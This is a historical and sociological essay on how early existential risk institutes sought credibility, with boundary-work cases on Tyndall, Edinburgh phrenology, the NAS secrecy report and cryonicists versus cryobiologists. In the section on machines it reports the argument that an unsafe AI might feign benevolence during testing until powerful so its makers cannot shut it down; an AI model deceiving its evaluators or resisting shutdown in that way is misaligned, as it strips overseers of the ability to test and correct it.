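# Credibility and Boundary Drawing in Early Existential Risk Research

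## The early existential risk community and its image problem

Existential risk research is the study of dangers that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. These include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and, more controversially, machines far more intelligent than people. Scientists had warned about some of these dangers since 1945, but a field with its own name and institutes developed later. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) date the field's beginning to a single paper that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2002.

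For about fifteen years the field was a small community centred on the Singularity Institute in the United States, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and, towards the end, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Its members thought they were working on one of the most important problems in the world, but many scientists saw their work as science fiction.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He did not count a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

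Bostrom's definition also made the subject hard to argue about, because it says a risk exists whenever people cannot rule out the disaster given what they know at the time. The first atomic bomb test qualifies because some of those involved feared it might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know that it could not have. A decade without a disaster therefore doesn't show that people who warned of a risk were wrong.

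### The argument about machines

The community's best-known worry began with the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine clever enough to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) gave the Singularity Institute's version in a few pages in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. A program that could do AI research as well as a person would improve itself, and the improved version would be better at finding the next improvement. They conceded that the easy gains come early and that returns might then diminish, but still expected the process to be fast, partly because there might by then be plenty of spare hardware to run many copies at high speed.

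Such a machine's actions would depend on its goals, and the argument does not assume malice. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and material, which people also need to stay alive. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that testing might not reveal an unsafe system, because it might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful to keep its makers from destroying it. They also argued that giving a machine decent values would be difficult. Human values are too complicated to list, and a list that looked good in 1800 might have led the machine to defend slavery.

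They gave no date for human-level AI, writing that nobody could be very confident it would arrive within a few decades and that nobody could rule it out. They thought the stakes were large enough that this was sufficient reason to start work. The argument has several linked steps, and a reader could accept the claims about goals while doubting those about speed. In 2010 nobody had a machine on which to test any of these claims.

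### A short chronology

- July 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, since January 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its official purpose up to 2006 as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. It began, in other words, as a project to build the machine.
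- March 2002: Bostrom, then at Yale, published the paper on existential risks in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.
- 2005: Bostrom founded FHI. The money was a small part of a gift to Oxford of more than £70 million from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, as Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, recounts. It paid for a few people for three years.
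- May 2006: The Singularity Institute held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. It ran the conference annually until 2012 and then sold it.
- November 2006: Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky also wrote. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used those posts to start a second site, LessWrong.
- 2012: The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn formed a Cambridge Project for Existential Risk, which The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) announced in June. In November the Associated Press, in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), reported that the university planned to launch the resulting centre, CSER, the next year.
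- 2014 and 2015: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. A long *New Yorker* profile followed, which Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*, passed on to readers of the Future of Life Institute, another new organisation in the field.

### Why outsiders were wary

Much of the community's image problem came from its ties to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, had both belonged to an online transhumanist group called the Extropians. According to The New Republic, *Wired* introduced the group to the public in 1994 as people who hoped to become "more than human", download their brains and have their bodies preserved in the cold. This last idea,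 cryonics, involves freezing the dead in case a later age can revive them, and it has very little scientific standing.

The Singularity Institute also had ties to transhumanist and life extension groups. Yudkowsky posted a founding document, "The Plan to Singularity", to the Extropians' mailing list on 1 January 2000. According to Timelines, the institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005, and in 2005 it gave talks on AI and existential risk at a life extension conference run by the Immortality Institute.

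Transhumanism was also part of the theory, so an outsider could not put the connection down to social accident. Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential disasters into four kinds, and three of the four definitions refer to "posthumanity" or a "posthuman" civilisation. In one kind, humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. Beard and Torres think that most people, including academics, do not share such aims and would therefore find the field absurd. They rightly add that this does not make the field's claims untrue, but few people hearing of the subject for the first time were likely to judge its claims separately from its aims.

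A tenured academic who joined in the community's online discussions reported that telling people "I study the Singularity" got much the same reaction as telling them about having signed up for cryonics. The academic was thankful for tenure, and mentioned in passing an unsuccessful attempt at promotion to full professor. This is one person's account, and the reason the promotion failed is unknown, but it shows how one participant expected colleagues to regard the subject.

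Another part of the image problem was that Yudkowsky, the community's leading writer on AI, held no academic post and published mostly on blogs and the institute's own website. A science journalist who interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, and remembered the interview going badly, later wrote *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* for a *Scientific American* blog. The piece opens with smart people "who believe things I find preposterous", and lists Yudkowsky alongside a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

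FHI, by contrast, had 40 journal papers in its first twenty months or so, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Even at FHI, Sandberg recalls, many topics once drew "sneers of derision".

None of the usual shortcuts for judging unfamiliar claims worked well for existential risk. The people making the claims often lacked degrees or journal publications, and no experiment could settle the question. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who took the subject more seriously than most, wrote in the comments to GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that most of the arguments for working on existential risk sounded as though they would be equally good whatever the facts about the world, the specific project or the people running it. He preferred projects that should produce some tangible result fairly soon, because their mistakes can then be found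 and corrected.

This objection is better than the ones about cryonics or blogs because it concerns the community's reasoning rather than its members. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers some support for it. After reading the community's old papers and mailing lists, the post's author thought Yudkowsky's record of predictions was worse than expected. The author concedes that the way the examples were chosen affects how strongly they support this conclusion, but some of the wariness was probably justified.

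In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The list of participants in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* includes Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz, but nobody from the Singularity Institute or FHI. The panel members were the most senior AI researchers to have considered the existential risk community's central claim, and Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. They traced the public's fears to popular novels and movies, and the group that had looked into the matter suggested telling people how unlikely such radical outcomes were. The panel did want more research on verifying what complex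 systems will do, and some members wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion".

### What credibility was for

The community could not ignore its image problem because it needed things from other people, starting with money. In a 2010 post, Karnofsky wrote that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion" of AI, but also that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. Some of the reasons for doubting the institute were ordinary, such as its report of $118,803 in theft in 2009. In its early years, FHI could pay only three researchers besides its director, and all its private donors together gave it £760,000 before 2016. In 2018, when the subject was far more respectable, a single funder granted it £13.3 million.

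The community also needed recruits, and it lost people it should have won over. In August 2010, LessWrong's readers argued over whether the Singularity Institute's more extravagant statements were turning people against the whole subject. One reader, commenting under the post *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, claimed to be the sort of person who should be easy to win over, open to contrarian views and suspicious of official respectability, and thought the post had if anything understated the problem. Another kept reading only because they had known the site long enough to see that most people on it were sane, and thought a newcomer would find it "cranky".

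Yet many visiting fellows first learned of the institute through the same site, and several of its larger donors found it through a Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky published online in instalments. A style that repelled professors could attract programmers and their money, so credibility always depended on the audience.

Academic publication mattered most at Oxford. Sandberg writes that FHI's staff felt strong pressure to produce papers that were "academically legible", and that outside faculty members sat on the panels that appointed them. FHI's first big project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. The staff delivered the promised papers and used the project as cover, or what Sandberg calls a "protected space", to work on the questions they really cared about.

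Finally, the community needed AI researchers to listen, because they would build the machines. Sandberg says that many of them doubted there was any real science in AI safety, and that FHI's members began publishing at AI conferences partly in response.

These are all cases of credibility management, which means deliberately choosing names, allies, venues and wording so that others will take one's claims seriously. Everyone who wants to be heard does some of it, including a scientist who leaves a wild guess out of a grant application.

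Credibility is separate from being right. The Singularity Institute's change of name did not alter the chance that a machine would escape human control. The eminence of the AAAI panellists did not make them right either, though it was a fair reason for a layperson to listen to them.

People can improve their standing without saying anything false, by ordering true statements carefully or by leaving some out. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists ways the world might suddenly end, ranked roughly by likelihood. The possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off comes third, just below nuclear war and just above badly programmed superintelligence. Bostrom saw that this might look frivolous but kept it in because he thought leaving it out would be intellectually dishonest. Someone managing the field's image would at least have been tempted to cut it, which would have made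 the paper more persuasive but less candid.

By 2015 the community had money, famous supporters and an audience at the United Nations, but its strategies may not fully explain that success. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, recalls in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides, that in 2008 and 2009 the warnings came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist, and that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. Selman lists technical and commercial reasons for the change and does not mention persuasion by philosophers. Machines had finally begun to see and hear, neural networks had succeeded where few expected it, and large companies were investing on a new scale. This is one researcher's account, but if it is even partly right, the community would have gained some of its respect whatever it called itself.

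The strategies also carried risks. People who watch their reputation closely may stop saying some of what they believe, avoid subjects and allies that deserve attention, and come to rely on the few colleagues who already agree with them. These habits would seriously hinder a group whose purpose was to notice dangers that everyone else had missed.

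## Boundary-work: how scientists decide what counts as science

In 2009 the AAAI panel traced the public's fears about AI to popular novels and movies. Whatever the panellists intended, this classed worries about runaway machines as fiction and their own scepticism as science. Sociologists call it boundary-work when people describe science in a way that excludes others, in order to win or protect authority. The existential risk community was often the target of boundary-work, and did some itself.

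### Two questions about the same line

Philosophers have tried to say what separates science from non-science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), the underlying question is which beliefs people have good reason to hold. Karl Popper proposed that a scientific claim must be capable of conflicting with some possible observation. Critics pointed out that astrology passes this test, since people have checked its predictions and found them false. Popper replied that a doctrine stops being scientific when its promoters won't accept a refutation. Thomas Kuhn thought the difference lay in what practitioners can do when a prediction fails. An astronomer can treat the failure as a puzzle to work on, while an astrologer can only explain it away.

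None of these answers has won general agreement, although philosophers agree much more about particular cases. In 1983 the philosopher Larry Laudan called the question uninteresting and probably intractable, but Pigliucci, another philosopher, disputes this.

In the same year, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn pointed out in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) that people routinely separate science from non-science without an answer from philosophers. For example, schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Gieryn therefore asked how people draw the line in practice, and what they gain by drawing it there.

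Gieryn argued that scientists attribute "selected characteristics" to science, choosing the ones that make a rival look unscientific. Their interests guide the choice, but science does have the opposing features they choose from. It is both theoretical and empirical, both pure and applied, and sometimes open for anyone to check and sometimes only for experts. Gieryn called these tensions "strains". He expected boundary-work when a profession wants to expand its authority into another's territory, monopolise authority by expelling a competitor, or protect its autonomy from outsiders, and he gave a case of each.

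### Expanding authority: Tyndall against the Church and the engineers

John Tyndall gave public lectures at the Royal Institution in London in the later nineteenth century, when British scientists had few jobs and little money. His friend Thomas Huxley complained in 1874 that skill in biology was not reliably "convertible into bread and cheese".

The Church was one obstacle. It influenced what schools and universities taught, and people looked to it for help with natural disasters. The government asked for national prayers against cattle plague in 1865 and cholera in 1866. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid a few years later, clergymen credited prayer. Tyndall supported a proposal to have the nation pray for the patients of one hospital and then compare death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but the proposal caused a furious argument.

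Engineers were an obstacle for the opposite reason. They had produced steam engines and telegraphs, and many Britons believed they had done it without help from scientists. If so, taxpayers had little reason to pay for research.

Gieryn went through Tyndall's lectures and found two rather different accounts of science in them:

| | Science compared with religion | Science compared with engineering |
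| --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness | It improves the nation's material life | It needs no practical use, any more than Homer's *Iliad* does |
| Facts and theory | Scientists check their theories against observable facts | Scientists go beyond observed facts to unseen causes |
| Motives | Scientists give up cherished ideas that the facts contradict | Scientists want knowledge, while engineers want money |

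Odd as it seems, someone asking for research money had reason to play down the usefulness of science. If research was valuable only because it led to profitable inventions, the Prime Minister, William Gladstone, could reply that industrialists should pay for it, and he often did. Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the country's elite, were also more likely to make room for science as a noble discipline of the mind than as a way of making money.

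This inconsistency is the best evidence for the theory. If Tyndall had been reporting what science is, his account should have stayed the same whichever rival he was contrasting science with. Gieryn does not think Tyndall was lying, however, because both accounts were true. Scientists test theories against facts and also look for the causes behind those facts, and Tyndall stressed a different one of these to each audience.

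It is less clear whether Tyndall's boundary-work succeeded. Gieryn notes that public spending on civil research had reached £2 million by 1914, but Tyndall had been dead for two decades by then and much else had changed. Tyndall lost a more direct contest as scientific adviser on Britain's lighthouses. He wanted more basic research, but the government sided with the engineers, and he resigned in protest in 1882.

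### Monopolising authority: the phrenologists of Edinburgh

Phrenologists believed the mind had separate faculties, such as combativeness or benevolence, each with its own organ in the brain. They thought a large organ showed as a bump on the skull, so that an expert could read a person's character by feeling their head. George Combe, the leading phrenologist in Edinburgh, had a popular reputation as a genuine scientist until at least 1820. The anatomists at the city's medical school wanted phrenology kept out of science.

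The phrenologists and the anatomists both claimed to be scientists, so they argued about what a scientist was. Combe thought phrenology could settle religious and political questions, and explained piety by the size of an organ of "veneration". The anatomists, who wanted to avoid conflict with the Church, said that anyone with such a mission could not judge evidence impartially. Combe invited audiences to examine heads and decide for themselves. The anatomists answered that only trained people could judge claims about the brain, and the philosopher William Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology.

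Hamilton also tested one of Combe's claims, that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe kept the claim, saying that phrenology was an "estimative" science rather than an exact one, so Hamilton's measurements were irrelevant. Hamilton replied that there was no use arguing about a theory with no agreed scale.

The anatomists won. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts would not let phrenologists use its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused them a section of their own. Gieryn thinks the anatomists had a lot to lose, because phrenology challenged their theories, threatened the university's division of labour between anatomists and moral philosophers, and might have provoked the Church into attacking other scientists. Physiologists later took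 over some phrenological ideas without accepting the phrenologists as scientists.

### Protecting autonomy: the National Academy of Sciences on secrecy

By 1982 scientists in the United States had plenty of public money and were worried about government control. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from American research. In August the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at a conference of optical engineers. The next month a panel of the National Academy of Sciences published a report on secrecy and national security.

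As Gieryn reads the report, the panel separated the production of knowledge from its use when defending universities against blame for the Soviets getting American technology. It said that university scientists seek knowledge for its own sake and that what they publish is not a recipe for building weapons. The Soviets, it argued, were getting the technology mostly through equipment purchases, espionage and law-breaking companies, so the government should leave university research alone. Elsewhere in the report, the panel drew the line between pure and applied science much less clearly when it discussed funding. It said that America's technological leadership depended on this same university research, and mentioned that federal funding for universities had stopped growing about fifteen years earlier.

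The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since pure research can become useful later. The panel's argument didn't settle the dispute, and a few months later the administration began a high-level review of how to control sensitive but unclassified papers.

This case may be the closest of the three to the dispute over AI. The existential risk community was telling AI researchers that their own research might be dangerous, not just other people's misuse of it. A profession that wants to be left alone has a reason to resist that message whether or not it is true. No one has shown that this motive influenced the AAAI panel, but AI researchers very likely had it.

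### What boundary-work is not

Scientists often reject claims without doing boundary-work. They may be doing quality control, which means checking whether a particular piece of work is right, for instance by repeating an experiment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a biochemist misreads one experiment on a muscle protein, and colleagues point out the error without suggesting that the biochemist isn't a scientist. Hamilton's measurements of the cerebellum were also quality control, because they could have come out in Combe's favour, but his demand for an anatomist who would vouch for phrenology was boundary-work.

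Gatekeeping is control over access to journals, jobs and grants. People often justify it with boundary-work, but they can also do it without saying anything about the nature of science. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy*, describe this kind of gatekeeping at arXiv, the website where most physicists post their papers before publication. Since 2004 newcomers have needed an endorsement from established contributors. The founder, Paul Ginsparg, described the community as "our friends and the friends of our friends". The moderators also divert some papers by professional physicists into a category called "general physics". This category took about 30 of the 3,500 physics papers posted each month. Physicists know the label means a paper is not worth much attention, but a politician or journalist browsing the site would not, because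 the papers look like any others.

Public relations also differs from boundary-work, which requires a contrast with outsiders. An institute can advertise its work without comparing itself to anyone. In practice, all three can overlap with boundary-work, and a single rejection letter might contain some of each.

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the method changed, or only the description. Gieryn did not propose this test, but it works well on his cases. Tyndall's experimental method did not change when he criticised engineers, and Combe's "estimative" science was a new description of the old practice of feeling heads. By contrast, the study of the foundations of quantum theory did change its method. It was barely respectable for a long time, and in the 1970s some of its keenest students, in a group at Berkeley, were also interested in telepathy. It is now a large and fashionable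 field, and when Collins and colleagues asked a physicist what had changed, the physicist mentioned new experimental tests as well as new theory.

A weakness of the test is that people can also change their procedures for show. Promoters of pseudoscience hold conferences and found their own journals. So one must also ask whether people could ever learn from the new procedure that they were wrong. The Singularity Institute plainly could not learn this from renaming itself MIRI. FHI's journal papers are harder to judge. Referees who did not share the authors' assumptions could reject a paper, which was a real check, but they could not test whether a superintelligent machine would behave as the authors expected.

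### Newcomers face two ways

Tyndall, the anatomists and the Academy's panel all spoke for sciences that already had some standing, whereas the existential risk community was still seeking acceptance. Established scientists have drawn a line that excludes such a newcomer, and the newcomer has good reason to draw another that excludes people with worse reputations, to show that they are the ones who deserve suspicion. This two-sided position extends Gieryn's theory. His 1983 paper does not discuss it, although its example of Combe, an outsider who claimed to be an insider, comes close.

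The closest parallel in the literature is an anthropologist's study of American parapsychologists, who run experiments on telepathy and similar claims. Hess (1992), in *Disciplining Heterodoxy, Circumventing Discipline*, concluded that the boundary of science is "multiple and nested", and that almost everyone draws one somewhere. Hess spoke to twenty of these researchers at a conference in 1990, and thirteen reported some prejudice. One said that a head of department had sent an experiment's data to the incinerator. These are the researchers' own accounts, and Hess did not try to measure how common such treatment was. To cope with it, several first built a reputation in ordinary psychology, while others avoided strong claims or waited for tenure before admitting their interest. Many also denied any connection with religion, but according to Hess this did them little good because their colleagues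 still saw one.

Psychology was itself once a new discipline, and Sommer (2012), in *Psychical research and the origins of American psychology*, describes how its members struggled to make clear that they did not study ghosts. One of them, Joseph Jastrow, recalled that in many circles a psychologist "meant a 'spook hunter'". William James, the founder of the subject in America, made this harder by investigating mediums and wanting psychical research to be part of psychology. Leading psychologists who disagreed about much else united against the idea. James McKeen Cattell wrote in *Science* that the Society for Psychical Research was "doing much to injure psychology", a complaint about psychology's reputation as much as about the evidence.

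In December 1909 Hugo Münsterberg, James's colleague at Harvard, attended two séances with the Italian medium Eusapia Palladino and then told magazine readers that he had exposed her. In his account, a man hiding on the floor saw that she had slipped a foot out of her shoe and was moving objects behind her with her toes. James wrote privately that Münsterberg did not know the man and learned of the discovery only afterwards. According to the published minutes, Münsterberg declared at the moment of the discovery that Palladino was under proper control. Sommer's sympathy for psychical research shows, but the case against Münsterberg's conduct still looks fairly strong. Münsterberg may well have been right about Palladino, though, since even her supporters agreed that she cheated whenever she could.

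The psychologists had to decide which parts of their own founder's work counted as science. The existential risk community had a similar difficulty with transhumanism. Cryobiologists, who study living things at low temperatures, could try to protect their reputation by excluding cryonicists, but if the existential risk community had excluded transhumanists, it would have had to disown friends, supporters and some of its own published work.

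Newcomers also have to be careful which argument they use. If an existential risk researcher dismisses a doomsday preacher for having no testable evidence, an AI scientist can ask the researcher for testable evidence too. Tyndall could describe science in two different ways because he already had a post at the Royal Institution, but a newcomer who does this is more likely to seem evasive.

### Whether an exclusion was deserved

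The main objection to the theory is that it gives the same kind of explanation for every exclusion. The anatomists had interests to protect when they kept out the phrenologists, but they would have had such interests even if phrenology had been true. A reader can therefore accept everything Gieryn says about Edinburgh without knowing whether the anatomists were right.

Some sociologists admit this. Collins and colleagues write that their tradition leaves them "short of argumentative resources" for telling science from non-science. Their example is the detection of gravitational waves, which physicists announced in 2016. Within days, people outside the mainstream were publishing other explanations. If those critics were right, the roughly one billion dollars spent on the search had been wasted. A funding agency has to decide whether to take such critics seriously, and knowing that all scientists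 defend their territory doesn't help it decide.

Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018) tested phrenology directly in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*. They used brain scans of 5,724 people to measure the curve of the scalp at about 41,000 points on each head. They then looked for links with questionnaire answers and test scores that stood in for the phrenologists' faculties, such as the number of sexual partners for "amativeness", and found none. Some of the stand-ins were jokes, such as beef-eating for destructiveness, so this is not a very thorough test of each faculty. But they also found that the shape of the scalp was only weakly related to the folds of the brain beneath it. That result does not depend on the stand-ins, and phrenology cannot work without a link between brain and skull.

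The anatomists' side was therefore right about the bumps, but a group that deserves to lose an argument can still be right about something its opponents dismiss. In 1815 a writer in the *Edinburgh Review* called phrenology "thorough quackery from beginning to end", and also rejected the phrenologists' idea that different parts of the brain do different things. As Parker Jones and colleagues point out, that idea is now central to neuroscience.

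A sociologist can reply that explaining how a dispute ended is different from deciding who was right. The scans cannot explain why the university in Edinburgh turned Combe down, because brain scanning did not exist then. A historian who attributes the winners' views to evidence and the losers' views to interests will also miss the winners' interests. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), Gieryn went further and reported finding no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from everything else.

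This is a good historical reply, but an incomplete one. Hamilton had no scanner, but his measurements were a reason to doubt Combe at the time. Treating them only as rhetorical tools leaves out part of why a fair-minded listener might have sided with Hamilton. The reply is also little help to someone who has to act before the evidence is in, such as a donor in 2010 deciding whether to give to the Singularity Institute.

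Collins and colleagues suggest that such people should start from the mainstream view and then look at what the dissenters are trying to do. Work that an industry has paid for in order to create doubt does not deserve a hearing as science, and neither does a movement that wants to replace science with something else. Dissenters who try to keep as much of existing science as they can have a better claim. The existential risk community does fairly well by that standard, since it wanted to extend computer science rather than overthrow it. But the mainstream view counted against it, because the AAAI panel was sceptical.

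How much weight that scepticism deserved depends on how the panellists reached it. If they had tested the claim and it had failed, as Hamilton did with the claim about the cerebellum, their rejection would have been strong evidence. But they were experts in the much weaker systems of the day, and they offered an informed judgement while having a professional stake in the answer. That judgement deserves some weight, but less than a failed experiment. Being shut out does not count in a newcomer's favour either, although Combe implied that it did when he told people that experts had also rejected Galileo, Harvey and Newton.

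## Exclusion and ridicule: cryonics, nanotechnology and SETI

The phrenologists in Edinburgh lost to a neighbouring science whose members controlled the professorships and lecture halls. In the 1980s cryobiologists used similar powers against cryonicists, who freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them. Other subjects have been ridiculed by association, because they resemble something people already laugh at. Respectable scientists supported SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, but American politicians twice cut off its public funding, the second time with a joke about Martians. Researchers in the field call this problem the "giggle factor".

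The existential risk community could expect both exclusion and ridicule, because its claims annoyed scientists in neighbouring fields and resembled film plots.

### Freezing the dead

A cryonics team tries to start work within minutes of a patient's legal death. It pumps protective chemicals through the blood vessels to limit ice damage and cools the body, or sometimes only the head, to the temperature of liquid nitrogen, about −196°C. The body then stays in a steel vacuum flask indefinitely. Nobody knows how to reverse the process. Cryonicists hope that doctors will one day be able to repair both the freezing damage and whatever killed the patient.

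People who pay for cryonics don't have to think revival is likely. Burial and cremation are certain to destroy the brain, so even a small chance of revival may be worth the money. The Singularity Institute made a similar argument for starting work on AI. Objecting that the event is improbable doesn't refute either argument.

Robert Ettinger started the cryonics movement in 1964 with a book for general readers, *The Prospect of Immortality*. Mike Darwin's *Cold War* (1991) is the fullest history of the movement's conflict with science. Darwin is a cryonicist who calls himself one of the "generals" in that conflict and warns readers about his prejudices. He bases some of his account on letters and minutes, and some on private conversations.

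Even Darwin says the cryobiologists were not all hostile at first. In July 1968, when a New York group had to freeze its first patient at short notice, it telephoned the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe, who gave friendly, practical advice. Rowe later became one of the sternest critics of cryonics, known for comparing revival to turning hamburger back into a cow. Another cryobiologist, Armand Karow, took research money from the same group and wrote a column for its newsletter for nearly two years. In March 1969 he and four colleagues were still on the cryonics societies' scientific advisory council.

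Within about a year, fellow cryobiologists had pressed all five to resign. Karow told Darwin that the Society for Cryobiology, the field's professional body, had passed him over for its journal's editorial board because of the connection.

### The Society for Cryobiology closes its doors

In June 1981 Darwin went to the Society's annual meeting in St Louis, where the chairman of one session invited him to show slides of a cryonics operation. About fifteen people watched, and several stayed to ask questions. A sympathetic cryobiologist later told Darwin that exaggerated rumours of the talk had alarmed the Society's officers, who wondered what would have happened if a reporter had been in the room. By October the Society was refusing to admit cryonicists. The following June the movement's magazine, *Cryonics* (1982), reported that the governors had recently argued about the subject for several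 hours.

The president, Harold Meryman, tried to pass new bylaws at a business meeting that July without a quorum of directors, saying that they were all friends. Jerry Leaf, a cryonicist who belonged to the Society, objected, so the Society held a postal vote of all its members. They approved the bylaws by an overwhelming majority, so ordinary cryobiologists evidently agreed with their leaders. The new rules took effect on 15 September 1982.

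The rule was less absolute than cryonicists' complaints of a ban suggest. Section 2.04 of the Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995) allowed the governors, by a two-thirds vote, to refuse or expel anyone whose conduct they considered harmful to the Society, including anyone who practised or promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation". A member facing expulsion got fourteen days' notice and could petition the board. The governors could therefore choose not to act against a cryonicist, and Darwin writes of prominent members who were cryonicists in secret. The section already covered anyone who misrepresented the science of cryobiology, so the Society had no practical need to mention freezing the dead and did so to make its position known.

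The Society kept the clause until December 2017, according to a note that cryonicists later added to Darwin's article. A blogger had reproduced it in *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010) in February 2010, when the Singularity Institute was more than nine years old. In 2018 the Society adopted a statement that treats freezing the dead as a personal choice and calls it "an act of speculation or hope, not science". This is still boundary-work, but it no longer threatens the Society's own members.

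In 1985 the board also refused to publish research that cryonicists had presented on deep cooling and blood replacement in dogs. Darwin describes the work as unrelated to cryonics. The Society's president and treasurer defended it, and Darwin says the authors agreed to remove the names of their institutions and funders. The board voted ten to none, with one abstention, against printing the abstracts, saying that publication would be "detrimental to the Society for Cryobiology". Four years later the Society's vice-president said on television that peer review had found that the work was not genuine science. In the minutes, as Darwin quotes them, the only reason given is the Society's reputation, so the board's decision was gatekeeping rather than quality control.

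A letter from Peter Mazur, one of the Society's directors, to its lawyer the following year shows that the board was worried about more than bad research. Mazur sorted "body-freezers" into types. He had little concern about those who kept their beliefs private and otherwise did normal cryobiology. The most awkward were well-known cryonicists whose papers were "adequate scientifically", partly because they also published what Mazur considered pseudoscience. He feared that their presence would damage cryobiologists' careers and drive members away.

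Some of Darwin's other charges are harder to check. He says that in the late 1970s Meryman threatened a boycott of the company that made storage vessels for bodies unless it stopped supplying cryonicists. By his account, they then had no reliable commercial source for nearly a decade. His source was a manager at the company who wished to remain anonymous. He also says that in 1981 a supervisor threatened to fire a researcher, whom he does not name, for being a member of a cryonics organization. The researcher was already wearing the identity bracelet on an ankle to hide it.

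In April 1980 the cryobiologist Maxim Persidsky wrote to California's Board of Funeral Directors and Embalmers, calling cryonics a "gruesome practice, or rather cult" and asking for an investigation. Cryonicists obtained a copy of the letter under the state's freedom of information law.

### What the cryobiologists had to complain about

Darwin attributes the hostility largely to envy, ignorance and a dislike of the idea of suspended animation. Some evidence supports this. One leading organ researcher complained that the press ignored serious work in favour of "the macabre lunacy of the cadaver freezers", and Meryman wrote in 1978 that the goal of freezing humans was "deeply disturbing". But cryobiologists also had more ordinary grievances. People asking about cryonics often rang the Society by mistake. Several cryobiologists had told the cryonicists that they would have no quarrel with them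 if they stopped freezing people and funded basic research, but the cryonicists kept freezing people and charging for it.

Darwin's account also leaves out a scandal that very likely mattered. In 1979, nine abandoned bodies were found thawed and decomposed in the Cryonics Society of California's vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth. The New York society had already collapsed in 1974. Shoffstall (2016), in *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality*, a sociological history based partly on Darwin's archive, considers Chatsworth the most significant event in the history of cryonics. Persidsky wrote to the funeral regulators the year after the discovery, and the bylaw followed two years later. The dates don't prove a connection, but people who had just seen what could happen to paying customers had a reason to object that was unrelated to professional jealousy.

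The cryobiologists have been right so far on the main question, since nobody has revived a cryonics patient, but some of their arguments were weak. In a television debate in 1990, Alan Trounson, an expert on freezing embryos, insisted to Darwin that ice forms inside cells even when they cool slowly. In his article, Darwin replied by quoting a review paper by Mazur, who was not an ally. Mazur wrote that cells that cool slowly enough lose their water and do not freeze inside.

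A better criticism came from Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who thinks brain preservation deserves serious research. According to R. Michael Perry in the magazine *Cryonics* (2019), Hayworth set up a prize for preserving a brain's wiring, to challenge cryonics companies to "put up or shut up". After five years they had not met its terms. Hayworth wanted them to stop selling the procedure until they had shown in animals that it worked, because he thought selling it made civil discussion with mainstream scientists impossible. Perry replied that the companies' chemicals dry out brain tissue, which makes it hard to image by Hayworth's methods. In 2026 the advocacy group Cryonics Society reported encouraging results on how well one company's solution preserves the brain's fine structure. If the results hold up, they meet part of Hayworth's challenge, but they don't show that a preserved person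 can be revived.

Hayworth harshly criticized cryonics companies, but they could still win the prize with laboratory results, whereas no laboratory result of theirs could have satisfied the Society's board in 1985.

### Drexler and the chemists

Cryonicists needed an explanation of how someone might repair a frozen brain, and Eric Drexler gave them one in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed building machines on the scale of molecules. The most important, the "assembler", would put atoms together precisely and could make almost anything the laws of nature allow, including copies of itself. Large numbers of these machines might move through a frozen brain and repair it.

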